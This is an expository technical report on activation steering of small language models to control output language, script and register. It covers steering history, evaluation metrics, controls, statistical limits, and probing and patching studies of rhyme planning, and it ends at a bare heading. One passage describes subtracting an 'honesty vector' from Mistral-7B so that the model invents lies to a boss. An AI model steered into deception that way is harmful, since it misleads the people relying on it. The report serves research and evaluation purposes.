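# Activation steering with latent plan vectors: setting the output language and register of small language models

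## What activation steering is and what output form means

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes as it runs, called activations. It leaves the prompt and the model's weights, the values learned in training, unchanged. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two older ways of adapting a model, fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. Researchers have used steering to shift the sentiment, topic and politeness of a text. In principle it can also shift the text's form, meaning its language, script or level of formality. Whether it can do so reliably in a small model depends a good deal on how "reliably" is defined.

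### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns each token of the prompt (a word or fragment of a word) into a list of numbers, called the token's hidden state or activation. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in early steering work, each list holds 1,600 numbers.

The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2-XL. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the tokens that came before, and a feed-forward network (MLP) then processes each token on its own. Both parts add their result to the hidden state and leave the old contents in the sum. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the update for the token at position i as

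h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

Since every layer reads from this running sum and adds to it, researchers call the sum the residual stream.

Attention matters for steering because it is the only way one token's hidden state can affect another's. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each hidden state. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values. The model caches past keys and values, so a change to an early token's hidden state remains available to every later token. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that the last token of the prompt is therefore the only position with access to the whole input.

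After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's hidden state by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, and the program picks a token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by taking the most likely one. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

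Suppose a user asks about the weather in Lyon, and "The" and "Le" both have a fair chance of being the first token. If the program draws "Le", the text already contains French at the next step, which makes more French likely. A small push at the first token can therefore affect the language of the rest of the output.

### Adding a vector

The basic intervention is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

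In this equation, h is the hidden state of one token at one layer. The steering vector v is a list of numbers, the same length as h. The steering strength α (alpha) is a multiplier that the experimenter chooses, and h′ is the altered hidden state, which replaces h in everything the model computes afterwards. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) gives the same equation with subscripts on h for the layer and the token position, since the experimenter has to pick both.

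As a toy example, if h = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), v = (0.1, 0.4, 0) and α = 2, then h′ = h + αv = (0.4, −0.2, 0.5). In practice, v is often the average hidden state on texts with the wanted property minus the average on texts without it.

The usual justification for expecting activation steering to work is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode properties as directions in the space of hidden states. Ostermann and colleagues list language identity among the properties that researchers have proposed are encoded this way. Their account of steering requires only that the structure be roughly linear where one intervenes.

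*Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, a VGEL.ME blog post with working code, shows how changing only the multiplier α affects the output when the vector and prompt stay the same. It builds an honesty vector for Mistral-7B-Instruct and tests it with a prompt asking what to tell a boss after oversleeping because of a party. Subtracting the vector at a strength of 2 produced an absurd lie about a green sky and a night out on the moon. Subtracting it at 1.5 produced a plausible lie that the party had been a work event.

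### Output form, script and register

Output form is how a message is written, as distinct from the message itself. It covers language, script, register and length. The sentence below is written in two languages and two registers, with roughly the same message each time.

| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| English | Please notify us should you be unable to attend. | Let me know if you can't make it. |
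| Russian | Просим сообщить, если Вы не сможете присутствовать. | Дай знать, если не сможешь прийти. |

A script is a set of letters and other written signs. Several languages can share a script, and one language can be written in more than one. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) notes that Russian, Ukrainian and Serbian each use a different subset of Cyrillic, that Japanese draws on four scripts, and that Turkish moved from the Arabic script to the Latin one. The informal Russian sentence could also appear as "Day znat', yesli ne smozhesh' priyti", which is Russian in Latin letters. A steered model can likewise produce the right language in the wrong script, or the wrong language in the right script, so the two need separate checks. Script is easier to check because the Unicode standard assigns a script value to every character, with a special value for digits, commas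 and other signs that many scripts share.

Register is the level of formality or the social style of a text. In English, it shows mostly in vocabulary and contractions. In Russian, it also shows in the grammar. For example, "сможете" is the polite or plural form of "you can", and "сможешь" is the familiar form. Register varies by degree, whereas a sentence is usually either in Russian or not. Testing a claim that steering "made the text formal" therefore requires a scale and a threshold.

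Form and content can't be separated completely. A translator who chooses the familiar verb form in Russian conveys something about the writer's relationship to the reader that the English leaves open. But the distinction works well enough for most purposes. In a message saying that someone may not come, that fact is the content, and everything else, such as the language and register, is form.

### Small models, base and instruction-tuned

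"Small" has no fixed meaning for language models, and some definitions include models with nearly 40 billion parameters. This report covers models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters and uses models with 7 to 9 billion for comparison. Many models in this range run on ordinary computers and have public weights, which outsiders need to access the hidden states.

Model size could also affect the result directly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that larger models are better at preparing for a coming word. If a small model represents less about the text ahead, a steering vector may have less to change. Success with a 14-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence that steering will work on a 1-billion-parameter model.

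Most of these models come in two versions. A base model has learned only to continue text, so given "What is the capital of Peru? Answer in Spanish.", it may well continue with another quiz question. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests, and will normally answer the question in Spanish. This further training often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model on people's preferences and then adjust the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly.

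The difference affects whether steering is needed and how it works. Users can simply ask an instruction-tuned model for the output they want, so steering has to offer something that a request does not. Such models also expect the prompt inside a fixed template, so the last prompt token is usually a formatting marker rather than a word the user typed. A vector taken from one version may not suit the other, even if the two share an architecture.

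### Plan vectors, and steering once or throughout

As a working definition, a plan vector is a vector that we read or inject before a passage begins and that should set a property of the whole passage. For example, we might add a vector at the last token of an English prompt so that the entire answer comes out in French.

Some researchers use the word "plan" more strictly. Hanna and Ameisen call something latent planning only when an internal representation causes a specific later word or concept and also shapes the text leading up to it. In their example, a model that is going to write "accountant" first writes "an" instead of "a". In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues similarly distinguish forward planning, which creates the representation, from backward planning, which uses it to produce the words leading up to the planned one. Other researchers train a separate component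 to do the planning. For example, PLANNER, a system covered in the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), compresses a paragraph into a vector and conditions a text generator on it.

Language and register fit the strict definitions poorly. When a line ends in a rhyme, one can check the words before it for signs of preparation, but a French response is in French from the first token, so the output has no earlier words to check. The working definition therefore does not imply that the model plans anything. It covers only when the vector is added and how much text it is meant to control.

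Maar and colleagues' method is still close to what a plan vector for output form would require. They added a vector at a single token near the end of a poem's first line and checked which rhyme ended the second. In Gemma2 9B, steering towards "-ight" changed the end of a line from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". The method worked in most of 23 open models, the smallest of which had 1 billion parameters.

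The alternative is to add the vector again at every token the model generates. Both procedures use the same equation, but a vector added at every token acts directly on each choice of token, while a vector added once affects later choices only indirectly, through the cache and through the text itself. *VERS* (2026) explains that each edited state stays in the cache and every later token attends to it. The "Le" example above shows the effect through the text.

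Zhu and Zhu compared the procedures on Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models of 7 and 32 billion. Steering only the last prompt token often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, and it reduced accuracy on general tests less. In two tasks about output form, the model had to reason through a mathematics problem and then give its final answer either in a box or as plain text. Brief early steering still influenced the format of the answer, which came only after the reasoning. The experiments could not show whether a lasting internal state or the generated words carried the effect.

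Results for grammatical tense are less encouraging. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), the same vector could succeed, do nothing or cause degeneration (repetition or gibberish) on the same sample, depending on where it was applied. Steering the generated tokens worked more consistently than steering the prompt, although steering too late or for too long also caused degeneration. Tense has to be correct at every verb, whereas a format instruction needs to take effect only once. Like tense, output language has to be correct throughout the text, but each French word makes the next word more likely to be French.

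### Early history, 2019 to 2023

The idea predates current models. In *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) worked with LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry a running state from word to word. They froze the network and used numerical optimisation to find a vector that would make it produce a chosen sentence when added at every step. In their largest model, a vector of 4,096 numbers recovered at least 99 percent of the words. Each vector worked for only one sentence, so the result was more a proof that control was possible than a usable method.

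Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, moved the experiment to a transformer, the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. They found that adding the vector only at the first step worked almost as well as adding it at every step. In the sixth of twelve layers, the two methods scored 99.8 and 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs to 100. Adding the vector at the embedding, before the first layer, scored 34.

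They also averaged the vectors of positive restaurant reviews and those of negative ones separately, then used the difference between the two averages to flip a review's sentiment. "The taste is excellent!" did not change at strengths of 0.5 and 1. It became repetitive text about bitter taste at 1.5 and a fluent negative sentence at 2. Subramani (2026) writes in *Harnessing the Latent Space* that the 2022 work coined the term "steering vector", originally for a vector that reproduces one exact sentence. The term was later used more loosely for a vector that represents a general property, which is now the common meaning.

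Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, removed the need for the optimisation. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of hidden states from the other, and adds the scaled difference while the model processes a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In GPT-2-XL, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent.

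At this stage, about an hour of trial and error produced no vector that made GPT-2-XL write French. The vector made from the difference between "Je m'appelle" and "My name is" led it to write English sentences in which an "appelle" was first a mare and then a donkey. GPT-2 was trained almost entirely on English text, so this result is little evidence about today's multilingual models, but it shows that a vector can carry over the words of an example without the language.

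### Four tests of reliability

Turner and colleagues tested whether their vectors shifted the model's behaviour and whether the model kept its general abilities. Setting output form reliably requires similar tests, plus two more of how widely the result holds.

First, the whole text must be in the target language, script or register. An answer that starts in French and switches back to English after two sentences fails.

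A steered answer should also give the same information as the unsteered one and remain fluent. An answer that only repeats "merci" is in French but useless, so a success rate for switching language means little on its own.

The effect must also hold across prompts, and an average can hide whether it does. If one vector puts half of all answers entirely into French and leaves the rest in English, and another makes every answer half French, both produce the same average share of French. Users of the first vector will want to know which prompts fail. Ostermann and colleagues call roughly this property "reliability", meaning behaviour that stays stable under repeated trials and varied inputs.

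Last, it must hold across models and languages. A vector usually cannot be reused in another model. For example, a list of 1,600 numbers made for GPT-2-XL does not fit a model whose hidden states have 4,096. The procedure for making and injecting a vector must therefore carry over from one model to the next, and from pairs such as English and French to pairs that differ in script or in the amount of training text. Ostermann and colleagues judge that the literature commonly demonstrates reliability and specificity for steering with simple difference vectors, but they rate the evidence as mixed for generalization to settings absent when the vector was made.

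## Measuring whether the form changed and the content survived

Researchers mostly use software to check whether steered outputs have the new form and kept their content, because the experiments produce more text than people can read. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) generated over 1.26 million outputs with two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Every automatic measure passes some bad outputs and rejects some good ones, so a method's apparent success depends partly on which measure is used.

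### Identifying the language

Most studies of language steering use fastText, a text classifier. It breaks a text into words and short strings of letters, looks up a learned vector for each, and combines these vectors into one. A final layer turns that vector into a probability for every language the program covers, and the most probable language becomes the label.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language steering with the same 70 questions in each of 32 languages, gives each answer one such label. Its measure of the switch is language forcing success:

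LFS = outputs labelled as the target language / all outputs

A single language label for a whole answer can hide a change of language partway through. An answer with three French paragraphs and a final one in English will probably still get the label "French".

In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) looked for changes of language in the answers of unsteered models, using fastText to identify the language of each line. Their line-level pass rate is the share of answers in which every line is in the right language. It is much stricter than line-level accuracy, the share of correct lines across all answers. If ten answers have ten lines each, and every answer contains one English line that should be in another language, the accuracy is 90 percent and the pass rate is zero.

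They also looked for stray words. In languages with a non-Latin script, such as Russian or Arabic, they searched for words from an English dictionary, leaving out capitalised entries because these are often names or acronyms. In languages with the Latin script, they searched for characters from outside it, so this check misses an English word in a French answer. The word-level pass rate covers only answers that have already passed the line test, which can make it misleading by itself. If a model is asked for 100 answers in Arabic and writes 99 of them in English, the line-level rate is 1 percent, but the word-level rate can be 100 percent.

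Short texts are hard to classify, and Marchisio and colleagues ran fastText only on sequences of more than four words. *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) reports that one simple classifier, tested across six languages, was 84.0 percent accurate on texts below 50 characters, 95.6 percent from 50 to 150, and 100 percent above that. With this classifier, a steering method that always produced the right language would appear to fail on about one short answer in six. Open-ended questions that need several sentences reduce the problem. The limit on output length also matters. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) stopped each output after 50 tokens, so their success rates do not measure whether a longer answer would have gone back to English.

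Closely related languages cause identification errors at any text length. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) describes language identification as nearly perfect for languages with plenty of training text but still unreliable for closely related languages and dialects. Missing accents in French or Vietnamese also lower accuracy.

Some sentences have no single correct language label. Fedorova, Frydenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-label Scandinavian Language Identification (SLIDE)*, had annotators check sentences in Danish, Swedish and the two written standards of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk. About 5 percent of the sentences, and 16 percent of those with fewer than six words, were valid in more than one of the four. When a classifier gives only one label, they count it as correct if it is among the valid ones.

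A language classifier's set of labels can cause mistakes, as Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues found in *OpenLID-v3* (2026). An earlier version of their classifier covered Serbian only in Cyrillic and labelled Serbian in Latin letters as Bosnian or Croatian. In one large web corpus, half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian. A model successfully steered into Serbian could therefore fail the test if it wrote in Latin letters. The earlier version also had no label for text that is not in any language, so it labelled gibberish as a language, and a steered output that has collapsed can count as a success. OpenLID-v3 adds a "not a language" label.

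### Counting characters

If the source and target languages use different scripts, one can count characters instead. Srivastav measured the share of generated characters that were Chinese. Unsteered answers to Chinese prompts scored 0.890, so a threshold of 1 would reject ordinary Chinese answers. One of these answers, for example, gives Bob Dylan's name in Chinese and then again in Latin letters.

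Digits and punctuation can lower the ratio as well. Leaving out every character that the Unicode Consortium doesn't assign to a specific script gives a cleaner measure:

script ratio = characters in the target script / characters with any specific script value

Names in Latin script can still lower the script ratio of correct text. The Russian sentence "Установите Python и откройте Visual Studio Code" ("Install Python and open Visual Studio Code") has 19 Cyrillic letters and 22 Latin ones, so its ratio is only 0.46. A sensible threshold is therefore based on the ratios of ordinary answers to the same questions in the target language.

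A high ratio doesn't guarantee the right language or even readable text. Ukrainian scores as well as Russian on a count of Cyrillic letters, and so does a single Cyrillic letter repeated over and over. When Srivastav steered Qwen's last layer towards Chinese, the ratio was close to 1 at every strength above zero, but steering at that layer tended to produce repetitive loops.

For languages that share a script, Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, counted letters that only one of the two uses. Norwegian has æ and ø where Swedish has ä and ö. With c for the number of such letters, the measure is

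exclusive share = c(target) / (c(target) + c(source))

They treated an output as switched once the share reached 0.5. The count needs no classifier and works on short texts if they contain at least one of the letters. "Jeg bor i Oslo" ("I live in Oslo") has none, so its share is undefined. "Hun bor i Malmö" ("She lives in Malmö") is also Norwegian, but its only exclusive letter is Swedish, so its share is zero. The method also can't separate Norwegian from Danish, which has the same letters. The SLIDE researchers tried to stop their classifiers from relying on these letters by adding over 10,000 training sentences that contain a neighbouring language's letters, for example in names and quotations.

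### Checking fluency and meaning

The simplest check for degeneration is to count repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n words or tokens. One common version is

repetition = 1 − distinct n-grams / all n-grams

The text "merci merci merci merci" contains three two-word sequences, all the same, so its repetition score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Srivastav used a repetition rate together with entropy, which is low when a few tokens dominate. Neither measure can detect nonsense made of varied words.

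Perplexity can detect some of it. It measures how poorly a second language model predicts the text, and its logarithm is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ)

where N is the number of words and p is the probability that the second model gave to each one. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, compute it with an n-gram model, which predicts each word from only the few before it. They avoid neural models because these are prone to repetition themselves and may rate a repetitive text as good. An output passes if L is no more than two standard deviations above the average for unsteered text in the target language. The limit has no lower end, so a loop of very common words might still pass, and the repetition count remains useful.

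Small errors are harder to catch. One of Srivastav's steered outputs begins "Esper que la información sea útil", where the first word should be "Espero" ("I hope"). A classifier will almost certainly label this as Spanish, and one misspelled word may barely change the perplexity of a long answer.

To check meaning across languages, researchers often use sentence embeddings. An embedding model such as LaBSE turns a sentence into a vector and places translations of the same sentence close together. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

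sim(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a.

Chou and colleagues used this measure to compare each steered output with its English prompt. Average scores ranged from 0.395 for French to 0.509 for Chinese. For comparison, two unsteered English answers to the same prompt scored only 0.456 against each other. This comparison is imperfect because the steered scores compare an answer with a prompt, not with another answer. An output that merely translated the prompt would score very well. The averages also count every output in the wrong language as zero, so they reflect both meaning and language. When steering toward French, 85.2 percent of outputs were in the right language. If that figure and the 0.395 average describe the same outputs, those actually in French averaged about 0.46.

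Michaelov and colleagues avoid choosing a similarity threshold. They give the model a short story without its last sentence and compare the output with a plausible and an implausible ending, both in the target language. The output passes if it is more similar to the plausible one. Even an irrelevant sentence will be closer to one of the two endings and will pass about half the time by chance, so a pass rate near 50 percent is no evidence that any meaning survived.

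Another option is to have a language model judge the answers. *CLaS-Bench* uses Qwen-3-8B, which gives 0 to an unrelated or useless answer, 1 to a partly relevant one, and 2 to a clearly relevant and coherent one. Output relevance is the average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

OR = (1/N) Σ scoreᵢ / 2

N is now the number of answers. The instructions tell the judge to ignore an answer's language. This keeps relevance separate from language, but a method with no effect can then score highly because the model answers well in the original language.

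The judge's language skills are another source of error. When the prompt asked for Tibetan, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 65 percent of its answers in Tibetan, and average relevance was only 0.23. The low score may be due to bad answers or to the judge's poor reading of Tibetan. Having Tibetan speakers rate a sample would help to tell which.

### Combining the measures

*CLaS-Bench* combines language forcing and relevance in a harmonic mean, which it calls the language steering score:

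LSS = 2 × LFS × OR / (LFS + OR)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Suppose a strong vector puts 98 percent of outputs into French but makes most of them useless, so that relevance is 0.10. The score is 2 × 0.98 × 0.10 / 1.08, or 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.54.

But the formula uses only the two totals, and it can't show whether the same outputs did well on both. Consider a method with these results:

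| Share of outputs | In the target language | Relevant | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | Yes | No |
| 50% | Yes | No | No |

If half of a method's outputs are in the target language but irrelevant, and the other half are relevant but in the wrong language, then language forcing and relevance are both 0.5, and so is their harmonic mean, even though no output succeeds on both. A method that gave perfect answers half the time and irrelevant ones in the wrong language the other half would get the same score.

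The problem is smaller when both scores are high. If each output is either relevant or not, the share that succeeds on both must be at least LFS + OR − 1 and can't exceed the lower of the two scores. With LFS at 0.98 and OR at 0.86, between 84 and 86 percent of outputs succeed on both. The harmonic mean is 0.92, which still overstates the success rate.

Michaelov and colleagues instead require each output to pass every test. They call this adhered coherence and define it for a single output as

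C = 1 if all three of these hold, and 0 otherwise:

- the classifier's label is the target language
- sim(output, plausible ending) > sim(output, implausible ending)
- L ≤ μ + 2σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of L for unsteered text in the target language. The average of C over all outputs is the share that succeeded, which for the method in the table would be zero. They used this measure to compare steering methods in eight models.

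Requiring an output to pass all three tests also compounds their errors. If each test wrongly rejects 5 percent of good outputs, independently of the others, a perfect method scores only 0.95³, or about 86 percent. The definition also needs a plausible and an implausible reference answer, which most open questions don't have. For those questions, one can still count the answers that are in the target language and get full marks from a judge.

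### Controls

A score means little without a comparison, and the basic one is an unsteered run on the same prompts, which may not score zero. For each target language, *CLaS-Bench* can use the questions in all 32 languages, including the target, for a total of 2,240. A model that always answered in the language of the question would answer 70 of them, or 3.1 percent, in the target language. If its relevance were 0.94, its steering score would be 0.06 without any steering.

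Any large change to a hidden state may disturb the output, so researchers also test random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. The altered state is then

h′ = h + ‖αv‖ r

where r points in a random direction and has length 1. In layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav's vector for switching from English to Chinese raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994, while random vectors of equal length reached only 0.027. In the opposite direction, the real vector cut the share to 0.001 and the random ones left it at 0.866. The direction was therefore what mattered, and not the size of the change. The contrast was weaker in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where random vectors in the late layers also caused some drift in language.

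A random direction is a fairly easy control to beat because, in a space with 2,048 dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, including the ones the model uses for language. A vector for a third language would be a harder test because it also changes something meaningful.

Srivastav reports the relative size of each change as well:

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

In the earlier toy example, with h = (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and αv = (0.2, 0.8, 0), ρ is 0.73. ρ is more informative than α alone because the same α can be a small change in one model and a very large one in another.

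The practical alternative to steering is to ask for the language in the prompt. *CLaS-Bench* tests this with requests in English ("Respond in German") and in the target language ("Antworte auf Deutsch"). A fair comparison uses the same model for the request and the vector. Chou and colleagues steered the base version of Gemma-2-9B but gave the request "Please generate in [Language]" to the instruction-tuned version, because a base model may not follow it. Steering produced Chinese in 97.8 percent of outputs and the request did so in 35.6 percent, but part of that gap may come from using different models. The wording of the request may also affect the result, so more than one wording is worth testing.

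Finally, the final test should use different prompts from those used to choose the layer and strength. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 settings on the same 70 prompts, and each setting has a true success rate of 90 percent. If their errors are independent, the best one will typically score about 96 percent by luck. Michaelov and colleagues chose their settings on one set of stories and tested them on 1,512 others for each pair of languages.

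### How much a small test can show

A perfect result on a small test leaves room for a fair number of failures. If a method succeeds with probability p on each prompt, and the prompts are independent, the chance of 70 successes in 70 attempts is p⁷⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/70) ≈ 0.958

At 95 percent confidence, 70 successes in 70 attempts support only the claim that a method's true success rate is above about 96 percent, because a method with a lower rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of a perfect result. Supporting a claim of 99 percent takes 299 successes without a failure. The uncertainty is wider when there are some failures. For example, 63 successes in 70 attempts, or 90 percent, are compatible with true rates from about 81 to 95 percent.

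Translations of a question are not independent prompts. *CLaS-Bench* has 2,240 questions for each target language, which test a method across 32 source languages but cover only 70 topics. If a vector fails on a question about quantum computing, it may well fail on all 32 versions of that question. The calculation also applies only to prompts similar to those in the test, so a method's success on general-knowledge questions is weak evidence that it will work on, say, legal letters.

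Many studies estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping. This method creates thousands of new test sets, each the same size as the original, by drawing prompts from it at random and allowing repeats. It then recalculates the score on each set, and the interval spans the middle 95 percent of those scores. Bootstrapping works poorly for a perfect result. If all 70 prompts succeed, every new set also contains 70 successes, so the interval has no width.

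Running two methods on the same prompts and analysing the difference for each prompt keeps hard prompts from distorting the comparison, because they lower both scores. Qian and Scherrer did this with 10,000 resamples.

### Scoring register

Counting characters can't measure register, and people may disagree about it. Raters can score each text, for example from 1 (very informal) to 5 (very formal), or pick the more formal of two texts. Picking is usually easier, since one person's 3 may be another's 4. The raters should know the language well and not know which text the researcher steered.

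A study also needs to report how far the raters agreed beyond chance. Cohen's kappa is a common measure of this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 70 percent of texts formal and agree on 80 percent of all texts. By chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, well below the raw agreement of 0.80.

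For large experiments, researchers train a classifier on texts that people have rated. The classifier usually outputs the probability that a text is formal rather than its degree of formality, so a slightly formal email and a court ruling may both score 0.99. It may also rely on topic or length, so a vector that makes the model write about contracts could appear to raise formality. Testing the classifier on pairs of texts with the same content in two registers can reveal this problem. If the classifier and the steering vector come from the same examples, they may share accidental cues, which makes an independent set of ratings more important.

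Some languages allow a more direct count. In Russian, one can count familiar and polite verb forms and compare the totals, much as Qian and Scherrer compare letters. But this method counts plural forms as polite, and many texts don't address the reader at all.

A change of register can also affect the other measures. Fedorova and colleagues tested OpenLID-v3, combined with another classifier, on parliamentary speeches in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian. Among the speeches they got wrong, the combined classifiers most often labelled those with long, colloquial, poorly punctuated sentences "not a language". Perplexity can also rise on informal text if the n-gram model learned from edited text. Steering towards an informal register could therefore seem to damage the language when it has only made it more casual, unless the baseline is ordinary informal writing.

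## What the hidden state fixes before the text is written

A plan vector can only work if later tokens depend on the hidden state it modifies. Researchers have mostly looked for this dependence in rhymes and one-word answers, which appear in predictable places and are easy to check. Their results seem to conflict on whether small models plan at all, in large part because the tests differ.

### Forward and backward planning

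In forward planning, a hidden state represents a word at least two tokens ahead, or a property of that word such as its rhyme. In backward planning, this representation also shapes the words in between.

Hanna and Ameisen give the example of "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may keep it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning without backward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called.

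Researchers also disagree on what counts as evidence of forward planning. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, count a plan as present if they can decode information about the coming text from the activations. Hanna and Ameisen require that the representation cause the later word. Steering needs the stricter standard, because changing a part of the hidden state that the model doesn't use will not change the output.

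### Decoding the text ahead

The usual tool for decoding is a linear probe, a simple classifier that turns a hidden state h into a probability for each possible answer:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

The researcher fits the matrix W and the list b on examples with known answers and then tests the probe on new ones.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict tokens that a model had not yet written. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from token frequencies. In rhyming couplets, the second rhyme word came about eight tokens after the newline that ends the first line, and a probe on the newline's state predicted it far better. The advantage of the newline over the first token of the second line grew with model size, rising in Gemma 3 from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of up to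 8 billion parameters, it was not clearly above zero.

Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode whole paragraphs from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They took the hidden states at the blank line between two paragraphs and reconstructed the second paragraph in two ways. One method copied the states into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue. The other used a linear map to turn them into a text embedding, which a separate decoder turned back into text. They measured how similar the results were to the real paragraph:

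| Source of the text | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| States copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map to an embedding | 0.55 |
| New paragraph written from the full context | 0.82 |

The states at the break were therefore about as informative as the next five tokens. They revealed the topic more reliably than the details. The linear map's paragraphs were in at least a related subject area in 76 percent of cases, but only 3 percent shared details with some supporting facts. In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, the coming topic was barely detectable before the break, where the average similarity was 0.12, but similarity rose to 0.48 at the break. The prompts in these experiments named the topics in advance, so part of what the researchers decoded may simply reflect the request. Pochinkov and colleagues also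 leave open how much the model relies on this information when it writes normally.

Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing an animal. A small non-linear probe on the last prompt token predicted which of four common animals the model would write. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. They then used activation patching, replacing the last token's hidden states at every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In each model they patched, the output switched to that animal in under 10 percent of cases and usually kept the original one. The last token's states did contain information about the animal, but the choice of animal evidently depended mostly on something else, perhaps the earlier words of the prompt.

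A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, tried to decode the path that a language model had not chosen in a symbolic task. The probe scored 0.020, below the 0.195 of a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Sion treats this as a result about one probe on one set of tasks, not as evidence that the model represented no alternatives. Sion also warns that a probe may succeed by elimination, because the chosen path can reveal the other one. A probe for output language has an even easier shortcut, since it may only be detecting an instruction in the prompt, such as "Answer in Spanish".

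### Changing a later word

Steering and patching test causation directly. In the rhyme experiment described earlier, Maar and colleagues used models with up to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they collected 105 first lines, used 85 of them to compute difference-in-means vectors, and kept the other 20 for testing. They multiplied each vector by 1.5 and sampled 50 second lines per test prompt.

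Adding the vector at the last word of the first line worked in every model. In most of them, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the correct one. The rate was much lower only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the worst at rhyming without steering. The method was less effective at making the model choose a specific word. Steering between "light" and "night" changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

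The newline is a better place than the last word before it to test whether the model prepares a rhyme in advance. If the vector makes the representation of "brick" resemble that of a word ending in "-ain", the model may attend to that altered word when it generates the rhyme, so successful steering there does not prove preparation. A newline has no sound of its own, so any information it carries about the rhyme must have come from earlier tokens. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

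Ma and Rui reached a similar result by patching. They used five pairs of first lines, with 20 samples for each pair. In one pair, the lines ended in "fright" and "fear". The table gives the share of second lines that rhymed with the other first line in the pair when Ma and Rui patched all layers at one token.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
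| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the newline. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, influence shifted from the last word to the newline around layer 30 of 62, and the newline's influence peaked at 63 percent at layer 33. Five attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) did most of the copying between the two tokens. The other models used the last word throughout, even though a probe could predict the rhyme from the newline state in several of them. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test used only five pairs of lines, but the gap between 67 percent and 7 percent or less is too wide to be sampling error.

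### Changing the words before it

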